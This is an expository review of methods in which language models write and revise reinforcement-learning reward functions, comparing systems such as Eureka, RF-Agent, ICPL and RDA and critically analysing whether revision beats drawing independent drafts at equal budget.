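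RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree. Each reward is a node, stored with its training results and a short description of the idea behind it, and its revisions are the branches below it. To decide which reward to revise next, the system starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

(Q − Qmin) / (Qmax − Qmin) + λ · (√(2 log(Nₚ + 1) / N) + v)

Q combines the task score of a reward with the best scores among its revisions, and the fraction scales Q to between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the branch and Nₚ the number of visits to its parent, so the square root is larger for branches the search has rarely visited. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best rewards.

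Suppose the parent has 16 visits, one branch has eight and another has one. With λ at 0.4 and natural logarithms, the square-root term adds about 0.34 to the first branch and 0.95 to the second. Ignoring v, the search picks the second branch unless the first branch's scaled score is more than about 0.6 higher.

For the last term, v, the language model describes how an expert would carry out the task and rates how well the reward fits that description. Gao and colleagues added this term because early rewards for difficult tasks often all score close to zero, and the task score then can't be used to choose between them.

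Once RF-Agent has chosen a reward, the language model writes eight new versions of it. Two change its components and two change only its parameters. Another two borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. One draws on the revisions that led to the chosen reward, and one has to differ in structure from other rewards in the tree.

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and REvolve, which maintains a population of rewards and combines them by evolutionary operations. Each method could try 80 rewards on each of seven Isaac tasks. With GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged a normalised score of 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for REvolve. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70, Eureka 0.63 and REvolve 0.67.

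The cabinet task inflates these averages. On this task, the expert-written reward scores 0.11 and using the task score as the reward gives 0.04, so the formula divides by 0.07. Gao and colleagues also do not limit the result, as Ma and colleagues did. Recalculating the GPT-4o averages from the other six tasks gives about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka, so RF-Agent still leads, but by much less. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages are about 1.25 and 0.83, so RF-Agent's search seems to help a weaker language model more.

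The difference was also clear in a harder test on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, where each method used GPT-4o-mini and could try up to 512 rewards per task. On several tasks, such as stacking blocks, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the expert's success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. Eureka's original results came from GPT-4, which suggests that even many revisions may not make up for using a weak model to write the rewards.

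The training data of language models may include rewards for popular benchmark tasks. Gao and colleagues therefore invented two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. In the first, the robot must lie on its back, and in the second, it must run to a checkpoint and return. RF-Agent scored 0.73 on the first and 0.82 on the second, Eureka 0.64 and 0.52, and REvolve 0.59 and 0.63. All three did far better than training on the task score alone, which gave 0.12 and 0.05.

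Both parts of the design seem to matter. Scores fell by 18% on one task and 16% on another when Gao and colleagues allowed only edits based on a single reward, and by 22% and 15% when they allowed only edits that draw on several. Replacing the tree's selection rule with a simpler one, such as a greedy rule, caused a large loss on at least one of the three tasks they tried.

It is less certain that one search strategy is generally better. REvolve did about as well as Eureka in these experiments, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with equal training budgets, and REvolve came first on three of the four benchmark collections. None of the other five consistently beat the rest. The ranking may therefore depend as much on the tasks, the language model and implementation details as on the search strategy.

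## The case for revising the reward from judgements of behaviour

Eureka and RF-Agent both need a task score to choose which reward to keep. Even where a task has such a score, it may measure only whether the robot finished, not how. In the Eureka experiments, for example, the humanoid's task score measures only speed. A separate Eureka study replaced the automatic summary of training with written comments from a person who had watched the robot run. The resulting policy ran more slowly, so its task score would be lower, but most of the 20 users who compared the two gaits preferred it.

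Results like this support a third position, which is to revise the reward according to what people or models find wrong when they watch the behaviour.

### Written comments

In the interactive version of Text2Reward, the user's comment on the videos goes into the next prompt, the language model rewrites the reward, and a new policy is trained with the new reward.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, had to lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up, and the first policy made the robot lie the wrong way. The user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy corrected this. More training data would not have helped, because only the user knew which way up the robot should be.

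Xie and colleagues also tried comments on Stack Cube, which neither version of their prompt could reliably solve at the first attempt. They sampled three drafts with each version and gave two rounds of comments. With drafts from the prompt that included an example, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, and the policies also learned faster. The gain was smaller with drafts from the prompt without an example. Comments therefore seem to work best on drafts that already have a reasonable structure. Xie and colleagues suggest that a weaker draft might need its stages laid out first and the individual terms added afterwards.

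The method is meant for users who know nothing about programming or reinforcement learning, but the researchers wrote the comments themselves. They did so without seeing the code, but people who design rewards professionally probably know better than those users which comments will help. The experiment also did not compare the revised rewards with fresh drafts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the comments.

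### Choosing the best and worst video

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, ask less of the user. Their method, in-context preference learning, has a language model write six working reward functions, trains a policy on each and shows the user six videos. The user picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the two corresponding reward functions as a good and a bad example, along with the values of their components during training. It also receives information on how the good functions from earlier rounds performed, and another language model's description of how each differs from the one before. It uses all this to write six new functions. After five rounds, the user picks the best of the five winners.

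Yu, Tan and colleagues measure the effort in pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the winners adds four, for a total of 49.

Older methods that learn from human preferences need far more comparisons than ICPL. They train a neural network from scratch to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and use its output as the reward. Learning to press a button this way can take more than 10,000 comparisons. Yu, Tan and colleagues tested three such methods on the nine Isaac Gym tasks and claim that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold. On the seven harder tasks, the older methods scored lower after 15,000 comparisons than ICPL did after 49.

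No people took part in that test. A program chose the best and worst rewards by their task scores, so the choices had none of the mistakes and inconsistencies of real users. ICPL also has to train 30 policies per search to achieve the saving.

Most of the advantage seems to come from having a language model write the reward. Yu, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 reward functions without any feedback and kept the best, which beat all three older methods with 15,000 comparisons on the seven harder tasks. The preferences account only for the further improvement over these unrevised drafts, which averaged 27.4% on five of the tasks in the published version of *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

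Volunteers then took the program's place on the same five tasks, which they had no experience of, and the average gain over unrevised drafts fell to about 18%. Much of that average comes from the quadcopter task, whose score is an error close to zero, so an improvement from −0.041 to −0.018 counts as 55%. The other four tasks gained about 9% on average, and two of them only 1%. On every task, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the unrevised drafts' scores. These results are weak evidence that human choices improve the reward for tasks that have a usable score.

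The case is stronger for a task without a numerical measure of success. Yu, Tan and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person. Most of the first policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which gets the robot off the ground and would pass a simple height test. The volunteer instead chose a robot that was trying to jump with both legs but had not left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

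For comparison, the researchers ran five sets of 36 unrevised drafts, and a volunteer picked the best video from them. Of 20 other people who saw the two final videos in random order, 17 preferred the one from ICPL. All 20 judged the same pair of videos, so the vote shows that this jump was better but not how reliably the method produces such jumps. Still, the volunteer's first choice rewarded a promising failure over an unpromising success, which a height score could not have done.

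*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) gives people a similar role in a larger search. It calculates the fitness of each reward function in a population from human judgements of the policy that function produced. GPT-4 then creates new functions by altering an existing one (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover), and people's written remarks about a policy guide its refinements. Because REvolve keeps a population, a promising reward can survive for several rounds without being the favourite, whereas ICPL builds each round around one good and one bad example.

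The researchers applied REvolve to autonomous driving, where people can often recognise good driving more easily than they can define it. They compared it with an expert-designed reward, and compared its computing and data needs with those of Eureka and of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's preferences. A variant, REvolve Auto, uses automatic feedback instead of human feedback. We can therefore learn little about the value of human judgement from REvolve's high place in the comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* alone.

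Human judgement is hard to scale up because people have to watch another policy for every extra reward. Yu, Tan and colleagues also report that their volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while the new policies trained.

### A visual judge for each part of the task

A vision-language model can take over the watching. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, use GPT-5 both to write the rewards and to judge the results. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

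1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, usually between five and ten, and writes several reward functions with a component for each subtask.
2. A policy trains on each function, and the system records three episodes from each policy.
3. For every episode, GPT-5 receives 20 frames and the values of the reward components. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score in words.
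4. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask that led to unwanted behaviour, and then rewrites the reward to fix the problems it found.

A search lasts five rounds. It does not use the success rate directly to choose the winner, although GPT-5 is given the success test's code when it writes the rewards.

In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a box, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. During one search, the robot pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5, citing the robot's posture in the frames and a low hand-contact value of 0.14 at one step. Its explanation was that the reward for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands. GPT-5's revised reward calculates a contact score between 0 and 1 for each hand and multiplies the reward for forward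 movement by the lower score. A robot that pushes with its torso, or with only one hand, therefore earns little for moving the box.

The success rate would not have prompted this change, because the policy was already completing the task in the early rounds. Its alignment score, which rates how well the behaviour followed the instruction, was only 0.30 at that point and rose to about 0.68 by the end of the search. Eureka received the same instruction and also used GPT-5, but it reached only 0.28. Its robot threw or kicked the package to the target, which counts as a success.

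Lee and colleagues tested both systems on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench:

| | RDA | Eureka | Expert-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks: alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Tabletop tasks: success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Whole-body tasks: alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Whole-body tasks: success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The two systems performed similarly on the tabletop tasks, though only RDA plugged in a charger. On the whole-body tasks, RDA followed the instructions better but succeeded less often.

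The alignment scores need some caution because they come from another visual judge, GPT-4.1, which watched five videos of each policy and rated them on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one inside RDA to reduce bias, but RDA is still being tested on something close to what it was optimising. On the basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policy a perfect alignment score of 1.00, although the policy's success rate was zero. Without this task, RDA's lead on the whole-body tasks shrinks, with an average alignment of 0.60 against 0.46 for Eureka.

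In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks. Starting each round from the best earlier policy made little difference. Adding the visual analysis then raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The subtasks are less clearly useful. Lee and colleagues report that adding them raised success from 0.83 to 1.00, but their separate results for the complete system on these two tasks average about 0.83.

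### Comparing racing drivers

A judge can also compare policies instead of scoring them. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a driver for a realistic racing game from the single instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They used GT Sophy as their reference, a Sony agent that has beaten top human players with a reward that experts refined over a long period.

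In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and the system uses five of them to train one driver each. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of drivers, using video and logged driving data, and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the ten choices into a ranking, which here amounts to counting wins. One of the researchers watches the winner and comments on it, and GPT-4o uses the comments to write the next ten functions. The main system still depends on a person, but that person assesses one driver per round instead of five.

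The system chooses which five reward functions to train by checking how well each candidate agrees with the judge's earlier verdicts. If the judge preferred one recorded drive to another, a good reward function should give the preferred drive the higher average reward. The check takes almost no compute, but Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that it needs about 100 verdicts to predict results reliably. Each search collected at most 40, so the check probably contributed little.

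The researchers ran ten searches with the main system and ten with each of two variants. One variant writes and trains a single reward per round and so needs no judge, much like interactive Text2Reward. The other keeps the judge but uses a language model's comments instead of the person's. A final driver counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

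| Drivers trained per round | Who chooses | Who comments | Valid drivers | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Visual judge | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | No choice needed | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | Visual judge | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments made the larger difference to clean driving. With them, even a search that trained one driver per round did better than the fully automatic version, which trained five. The judge agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 79%, so its choices were not obviously the weak point. Current models may find it easier to pick the better of two drivers than to explain what the winner should do differently. The commentator was one of the system's designers, so an ordinary player might have helped less.

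The main system also learned to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible, two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in the game before. Each took only one search, though the only evidence of success is people's impressions of the videos.

### A metric written by the language model

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which the user describes the robot and the goal in ordinary language. Language models then write the metric without further human input or video.

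After the first set of policies has trained, one model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it. A second model writes one program that computes this measurement from the logged states and actions, and another that ranks the policies by the result. The two programs form an analyser. The system builds three analysers this way, and they vote on the best reward in every round. The winning reward's code and measurements go back to the model that writes the rewards.

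Voting helps if one analyser uses a poor measurement, but less if all three are based on the same misunderstanding of the goal. The analysers also stay the same for the rest of the search, so a wrong metric would influence every later revision.

The paper compares LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks, with ten searches each and a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Only Eureka could use a hand-written metric during its searches. LEARN-Opt's best reward matched or beat Eureka's on most tasks and did far better on the cabinet-opening task, where Eureka almost completely failed. With both systems, the average search did worse than the simulator's original reward on every task.

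Choosing the best of several searches also requires a metric, and the paper uses its hand-written ones. Someone without a metric would need another way to choose. The tasks are also easy to measure. Two of them ask a robot to run forward as fast as possible, so speed is an obvious metric for a language model to choose. The results show that a model can recover an obvious metric, but not that it could invent one for a natural-looking jump.

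### What a judge cannot see

A common objection to all visual judgement is that a video may not show what matters. A robot hand that grips a glass too hard can look the same as one that holds it gently. People have this problem too. In one of Yu, Tan and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot follows random movement commands. They left this task out of their human trials because volunteers could not tell from the videos whether the robot was obeying.

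The usual reply is that a judge can receive measurements as well as pictures. The Gran Turismo experiments support this. With video alone, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human experts on 63% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 71% with the logged data alone and 74% with both. RDA's hand-contact value likewise supported GPT-5's judgement of the frames.

But measurements help only if they capture the right thing, and in RDA they come from reward components that the language model wrote itself. The contact score in the revised package reward involves no contact force. For each hand it is

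exp(−5d) · 1 / (1 + exp(10p))

where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face, and p is the hand's position along the direction of travel, measured from the middle of the box. The second factor is close to 1 for any hand at or behind the rear face, which lies at p = −0.4. A hand that hovers 2 centimetres behind the centre without touching the box scores about 0.89. A hand pressed firmly against the same face, but 20 centimetres to one side, scores about 0.36. A judge that relied on this number would prefer the hand that isn't touching the box. A reading of the contact force would tell the two apart, but someone would first have to include it in the data.

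## Revising a reward compared with drawing more rewards at the same budget

Testing a revised reward takes another training run, which the designer could instead use to test a new draft written without knowledge of the earlier results. Revision therefore has to beat the best of several independent drafts tested with the same number of runs, not just the first draft.

Suppose a first draft works with probability 0.4, a training run always shows whether a reward works, and the budget covers three rewards. Three independent drafts all fail with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one works with probability 0.784. Now suppose the designer writes one draft and, if it fails, revises it up to twice. If each revision works with probability q, the chance of ending up with a working reward is

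1 − 0.6 · (1 − q)²

With q = 0.6, this probability is 0.904, compared with 0.784 for independent drafts. With q = 0.4, the two methods are equal. With q = 0.2, which could happen if the language model keeps a flawed design and only adjusts its numbers, revision gives 0.616. Revision is better only if the feedback raises the chance of success after a failure above 0.4.

Improvement from one round to the next is therefore weak evidence that revision helps. A reward that has just failed is easy to improve on, and in this example a fresh draft would do so 40% of the time. The seven failures that Song and colleagues repaired are weak evidence for the same reason.

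How much revision can help also depends on the task and the budget. If 40% of first drafts work, the chance that 16 of them all fail is about 0.03%, so revision can hardly add anything. If only 1% work, 16 drafts produce a success about 15% of the time, and useful feedback could make a large difference. Real rewards don't always clearly work or fail, as this example assumes. A reward that partly works may be a good starting point, which favours revision. Under either method, a short or unlucky training run can give a misleading result.

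### Eureka's test with 32 rewards

Ma and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023 with a budget of 32 rewards. In one test, GPT-4 wrote all 32 as first attempts. In the other, it wrote 16, received the reward reflection for the best one, and wrote 16 revisions of it. Revision produced a higher average score on both the Isaac tasks and the two-handed Bi-DexHands tasks. Ma and colleagues concluded that sampling more first attempts cannot replace revision, which they called "indispensable" for Eureka's final performance.

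This conclusion goes beyond what was tested, because the comparison stops at 32 rewards and a full Eureka search trains 80. Revision's advantage could grow in later rounds, because each round builds on the one before, or it could shrink as independent drafts get more chances to succeed. An average over a whole collection of tasks also can't show whether revision helped a little on every task or a lot on a few.

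### The BIRD sweep

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* extends the comparison to 80 rewards and many ways of dividing them into rounds. The comparison uses the paper's common framework, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), in which each method is a short configuration file listing its choices at every stage of the loop. Methods that make the same choice run the same code. For example, Eureka and RDA judge policies differently but rank them with the same code, so differences in how separate programs break ties cannot affect the comparison. The main experiments cover 21 simulated tasks, including Meta-World's ten-task set MT10 and four tasks in which a robot assists a person.

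For the sweep, the researchers ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidate rewards per search. They divided the 80 in six ways:

- one round of 80, which is pure best-of-N selection
- five rounds of 16, as in the original Eureka
- 10 rounds of eight
- 20 rounds of four
- 40 rounds of two
- 80 rounds of one, which is pure revision

The researchers trained a policy on each candidate reward for one million environment steps and scored each search by the highest success rate that any of its policies reached at any checkpoint. Because the early part of a search doesn't depend on its total length, they could also see what each arrangement had achieved after fewer candidates.

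After 16 candidates, how they had been divided into rounds made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. On one of the seven, pushing an object, fewer rounds did better, but the difference was no larger than the variation between seeds. Each result is an average of four to 15 searches, with a median of eight.

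*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* concludes that feedback helps where a task is not already solved. It lists four of the ten tasks as leaving clear room for improvement. These are the three tasks where more rounds did better and the pushing task, where they did not. The pattern fits the probability example, in which revision adds little when first drafts often work, but the rule is tentative because it rests on only four tasks, one of which is an exception.

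With all 80 candidates, even this advantage largely disappears. One round of 80 first drafts scored 0.01 higher on average than Eureka's original five rounds of 16, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.02). On the three tasks that still had room for improvement at this budget, the single round led by 0.04 (interval from −0.02 to 0.10).

This result could differ from Ma and colleagues' for several reasons, including the different tasks and language model. BIRD's main experiments use Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards, a much newer model than the 2023 GPT-4 that Ma and colleagues used. A newer model may write better first drafts, which would leave less for revision to fix. The researchers did not systematically vary the model, so this explanation is untested.

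They also tried changing the number of candidates from round to round. One schedule used rounds of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5, and another reversed the order. The average difference between them was only 0.01. On the three harder tasks, the schedule that started with the small rounds beat the single round of 80 by 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. This is the best sign in the sweep that revision still helps at a large budget, but it is one of 16 such comparisons, based on 12 pairs of searches.

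### Revision in grid worlds

Wang and colleagues report much larger gains from revision, with far fewer rewards per search. Nine of their tasks are grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells and chooses among seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking something up. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the shaping reward and revises it up to three times, each time after a probe run. The success rate is the share of successes in the last 100 episodes of the final training run. In the main experiments, each of the ten seeds has its own generated rewards, so an average over seeds reflects differences between rewards as well as chance variation in training.

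Revision improved the success rate most on two tasks. On DoorKey-8×8, the larger version of DoorKey, the rate was 58.3% with a one-shot reward and 97.6% with revision. On KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key to get through a locked door, it was 31.2% with a one-shot reward and 86.7% with revision. Both gains were statistically significant. A reward written by a person reached only 29.2% on KeyCorridor.

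These gaps do not measure the effect of revision alone, because the revised version also had more training episodes, more rewards, and a prompt that warned about common types of failure that the one-shot prompt did not mention. Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these advantages. The table includes the two on training time and the number of drafts.

| Reward | Total episodes | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
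|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's own reward only | 3,000 | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Environment's own reward only | 4,500 | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One-shot | 3,000 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot | 4,500 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three drafts | 4,500 | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Up to three revisions | Up to 4,500 | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Longer training did not change the one-shot result on DoorKey. On KeyCorridor, it raised the one-shot success rate by 23.6 percentage points, over 40% of the original gap. Some of that increase may be chance, because generated rewards vary so much. Wang and colleagues are right that extra training does not explain the whole gain, but it may explain much of it on KeyCorridor.

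In the best-of-3 experiment, Haiku wrote three independent rewards, each was tested in a 500-episode probe run, and the best was used for the final 3,000 episodes. On DoorKey, this achieved most of the improvement seen with revision. On UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a door, best-of-3 and revision both reached 24.3%. Revision kept a sizeable lead only on KeyCorridor, where it was 26.6 points ahead (confidence interval −2.6 to 54.8).

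The DoorKey result is close to the figure expected from the probability example. If every one-shot reward either worked or failed completely, a success rate of 58.3% would mean that 58.3% of drafts work. At least one of three drafts would then work 92.7% of the time (1 − 0.417³), compared with the 92.3% that Wang and colleagues observed.

The revision loop can use a fourth reward within the same budget. It probes up to three, and if none reaches a success rate of 95%, it trains the final policy on the last revision without probing it. In one DoorKey search, the three probe runs had success rates of 29%, 67% and 78%, and the final policy, trained on the fourth reward, reached 99%. A designer could use four independent drafts in the same way, probing three and training the final policy on the fourth if none reaches 95%. The same calculation gives this method a success rate of 97.0% on DoorKey,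 almost exactly what revision achieved.

For KeyCorridor, the calculation gives 67.4% with three drafts and 77.6% with four, so revision's 86.7% is somewhat better than expected from independent drafts. The estimate is rougher here because many of the rewards only partly worked.

The original KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% is also uncertain and may overstate what revision usually achieves on this task. When Wang and colleagues repeated the standard procedure with five seeds and newly generated rewards, it reached only 55.2%.

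### A small population search

Another experiment compares Wang and colleagues' loop with a small Eureka-style search. Haiku writes two rewards, each gets a probe run, and Haiku then revises the better one twice, using only the numerical results. The final policy trains on the best of the four. Each probe run lasts 375 episodes, so the search uses four rewards and 4,500 episodes in total, the same as the maximum for the revision loop.

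The population search scored higher than the original loop on both tasks it was tried on, with 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant. The original loop may have scored lower because it always trains on the latest revision, even if an earlier version did better, while the population search can go back to the earlier version. Both methods revise rewards, so this result isn't evidence against revision itself.

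### The same prompt for both methods

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison of one-shot and revised rewards, in which both start from the same, fuller prompt that describes the whole environment and warns of common mistakes. They used the language models Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran ten pairs per task. Within each pair, the one-shot version trained on the first reward as written, while the other version started from the same reward and revised it. Both used the same training seed.

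| Model and task | One-shot | Revised | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
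| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With Haiku, the better prompt raised the one-shot result about 21 points above that of the original experiment on both tasks. A better description of the task might therefore have given Haiku much of what revision added in that experiment.

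This experiment still doesn't compare revision with drawing more rewards. The one-shot version had a single reward, while the revised version could use up to four and had probe runs as well. Even if revision had clearly won, three more one-shot drafts might have done just as well.

### Why wide intervals do not prove equality

One method may still be better than the other, even though no difference is significant. For Haiku on KeyCorridor, the data are compatible with revision lowering the success rate by as much as 40 points or raising it by as much as 30. Five of the six differences favour revision, and the average difference is about 8 points in its favour.

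The test also had little chance of detecting an effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision did better in four of the ten pairs and tied in the other six. If revision had no effect, each of the four differences would be equally likely to favor either method, which gives 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns. In two of these, all four differences favor the same method, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. To account for the chance of a false positive in each of the six comparisons, the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six, which gives 0.75.

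No improvement in those four pairs, however large, could have made the result significant. For a corrected p-value below the usual 0.05, revision would have had to beat the one-shot reward in at least eight of the ten pairs, which is nearly impossible when the one-shot reward already succeeds almost every time in many of them.

To show that two methods are about equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, only two comparisons pass. One is DeepSeek's result on DoorKey, where the one-shot reward left almost nothing to improve. The other is the BIRD comparison between one round of 80 and five rounds of 16, which passes easily when averaged over all ten tasks. On the three harder tasks, however, its interval includes a 10-point lead for the single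 round.

The interval for KeyCorridor in the best-of-3 comparison extends almost 29 points on either side of the estimate. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of searches, so narrowing it to 10 points on either side would take roughly 80 searches per method instead of ten.

### Revision in other kinds of programming

Researchers have also compared repair with independent sampling in ordinary programming, where running a test takes much less compute than training a policy. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) gave both methods the same number of samples. On APPS, a set of programming problems, repair helped GPT-3.5 only slightly, and only when it started from many independent drafts. It was also hard to predict when repair would work.

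Newer models seem better at repairing their own code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with five independent samples on short Python problems. In repair, the model made up to five successive attempts and saw the error from the previous one each time. Repair matched or beat independent sampling for three of the four models, all but one with 8 billion parameters, and used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens across all four. The independent samples also used a more random setting than the repairs, so feedback was not the only difference between the methods.

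These results may not apply to reward design. An error in a program often points to a particular line, but a low success rate after training can have many causes, including bad luck.

Programs that produce a score are a closer comparison. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate search systems with two simple methods. One draws independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates programs in rounds and shows the language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

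Independent drawing matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system, on four of nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem, and the method with rounds did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems with 50 programs per problem.

However, independent drawing matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions, while the method with rounds did so in six. Seeing earlier programs apparently helped, even without selecting the best ones. Reward design also involves training a model to find out how good a program is, so this result gives some support to revision and suggests that a simple form of it may be enough.

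### An experiment that could settle the question

None of the reward design experiments directly measures q, the chance that a revision works after a failure. Researchers could measure it by collecting first drafts that failed. For each one, the language model would revise the failed reward using its training results and, separately, write a fresh reward from the original prompt. Each new reward would get the same amount of training. If revisions succeed more often than fresh drafts, revising with feedback is more useful than drawing another reward.

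With about 100 failed drafts, such an experiment would detect a difference between success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 roughly 80% of the time. If 40% of first drafts work, collecting the failures would take about 170 training runs and the two continuations another 200. The total of about 370 runs is less than the 400 needed for five searches of 80 rewards, though it covers only one task. A third continuation, in which the model is given the failed code but no training results, would show whether the results matter or a second look at the code is enough.

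Comparing a single step doesn't measure how gains build up over several rounds, so researchers would also need to compare full searches. Each method should have the same number of environment steps, including probe runs, and the same language model and prompt. The prompt can make a large difference. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a geometry problem, it found the best known result in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

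Complete searches also need repeating, because a single search is little evidence of how well a method works. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports ten Eureka searches for a reward that makes a four-legged robot run. The resulting rewards gave an average speed of 5.55, with a standard deviation of 2.17, and the best reached 7.82. The simulator's own reward gave 7.04. Someone who ran only one search could easily have concluded that Eureka was either better or much worse than the simulator's reward.

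The winning reward from each search should then be used to train new policies, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. The BIRD sweep counts the best score seen during the search, so it lacks this safeguard. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem when they used language models to design procedures for solving mathematics questions. ShinkaEvolve and independent drawing seemed to differ after three evaluations, but there was no clear difference after ten.

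Finally, researchers should choose tasks where first drafts sometimes work but usually fail. They could find these by training on a few dozen drafts per task beforehand. On tasks where nearly every draft works, such as DoorKey with DeepSeek V4 Pro, neither method can do much better.

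## Which parts of the feedback produce the gain

When a language model revises a reward, its prompt usually contains the old code, the task score, statistics from training and general advice on writing rewards. Any of these could explain an improvement, even the advice, which does not depend on training. Researchers can separate their effects by leaving out one at a time and repeating the search.

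### How first rewards fail

Wang and colleagues read the rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for their grid worlds and found two common faults and one rarer fault.

One common fault, called reward flooding, is the build-up of repeated bonuses. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect this bonus and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

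Haiku also often misread the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions (0 turns the agent left and 2 moves it forward), but some rewards used the wrong numbers for the actions. Others relied on information that the environment is not guaranteed to provide.

Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. This fault is hard to identify because an agent can also fail to learn from bonuses of a reasonable size.

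The DoorKey search that ended with a success rate of 99% shows how revision can remove flooding. The first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key. After 25 steps, holding the key had earned as much as opening the door. Haiku's first revision dropped this bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid than before. Its second revision raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for being stuck for 60 steps.

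### Warnings based on training results

After each probe run, a program compares the results with fixed thresholds and may add a warning to Haiku's next prompt:

- **Possible reward hacking:** the mean reward per episode is above 0.5, but the success rate is below 20%.
- **Weak bonuses:** the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- **Plateau:** after more than 1,000 episodes, the success rate is between 10% and 70% and has risen by less than 5 points.

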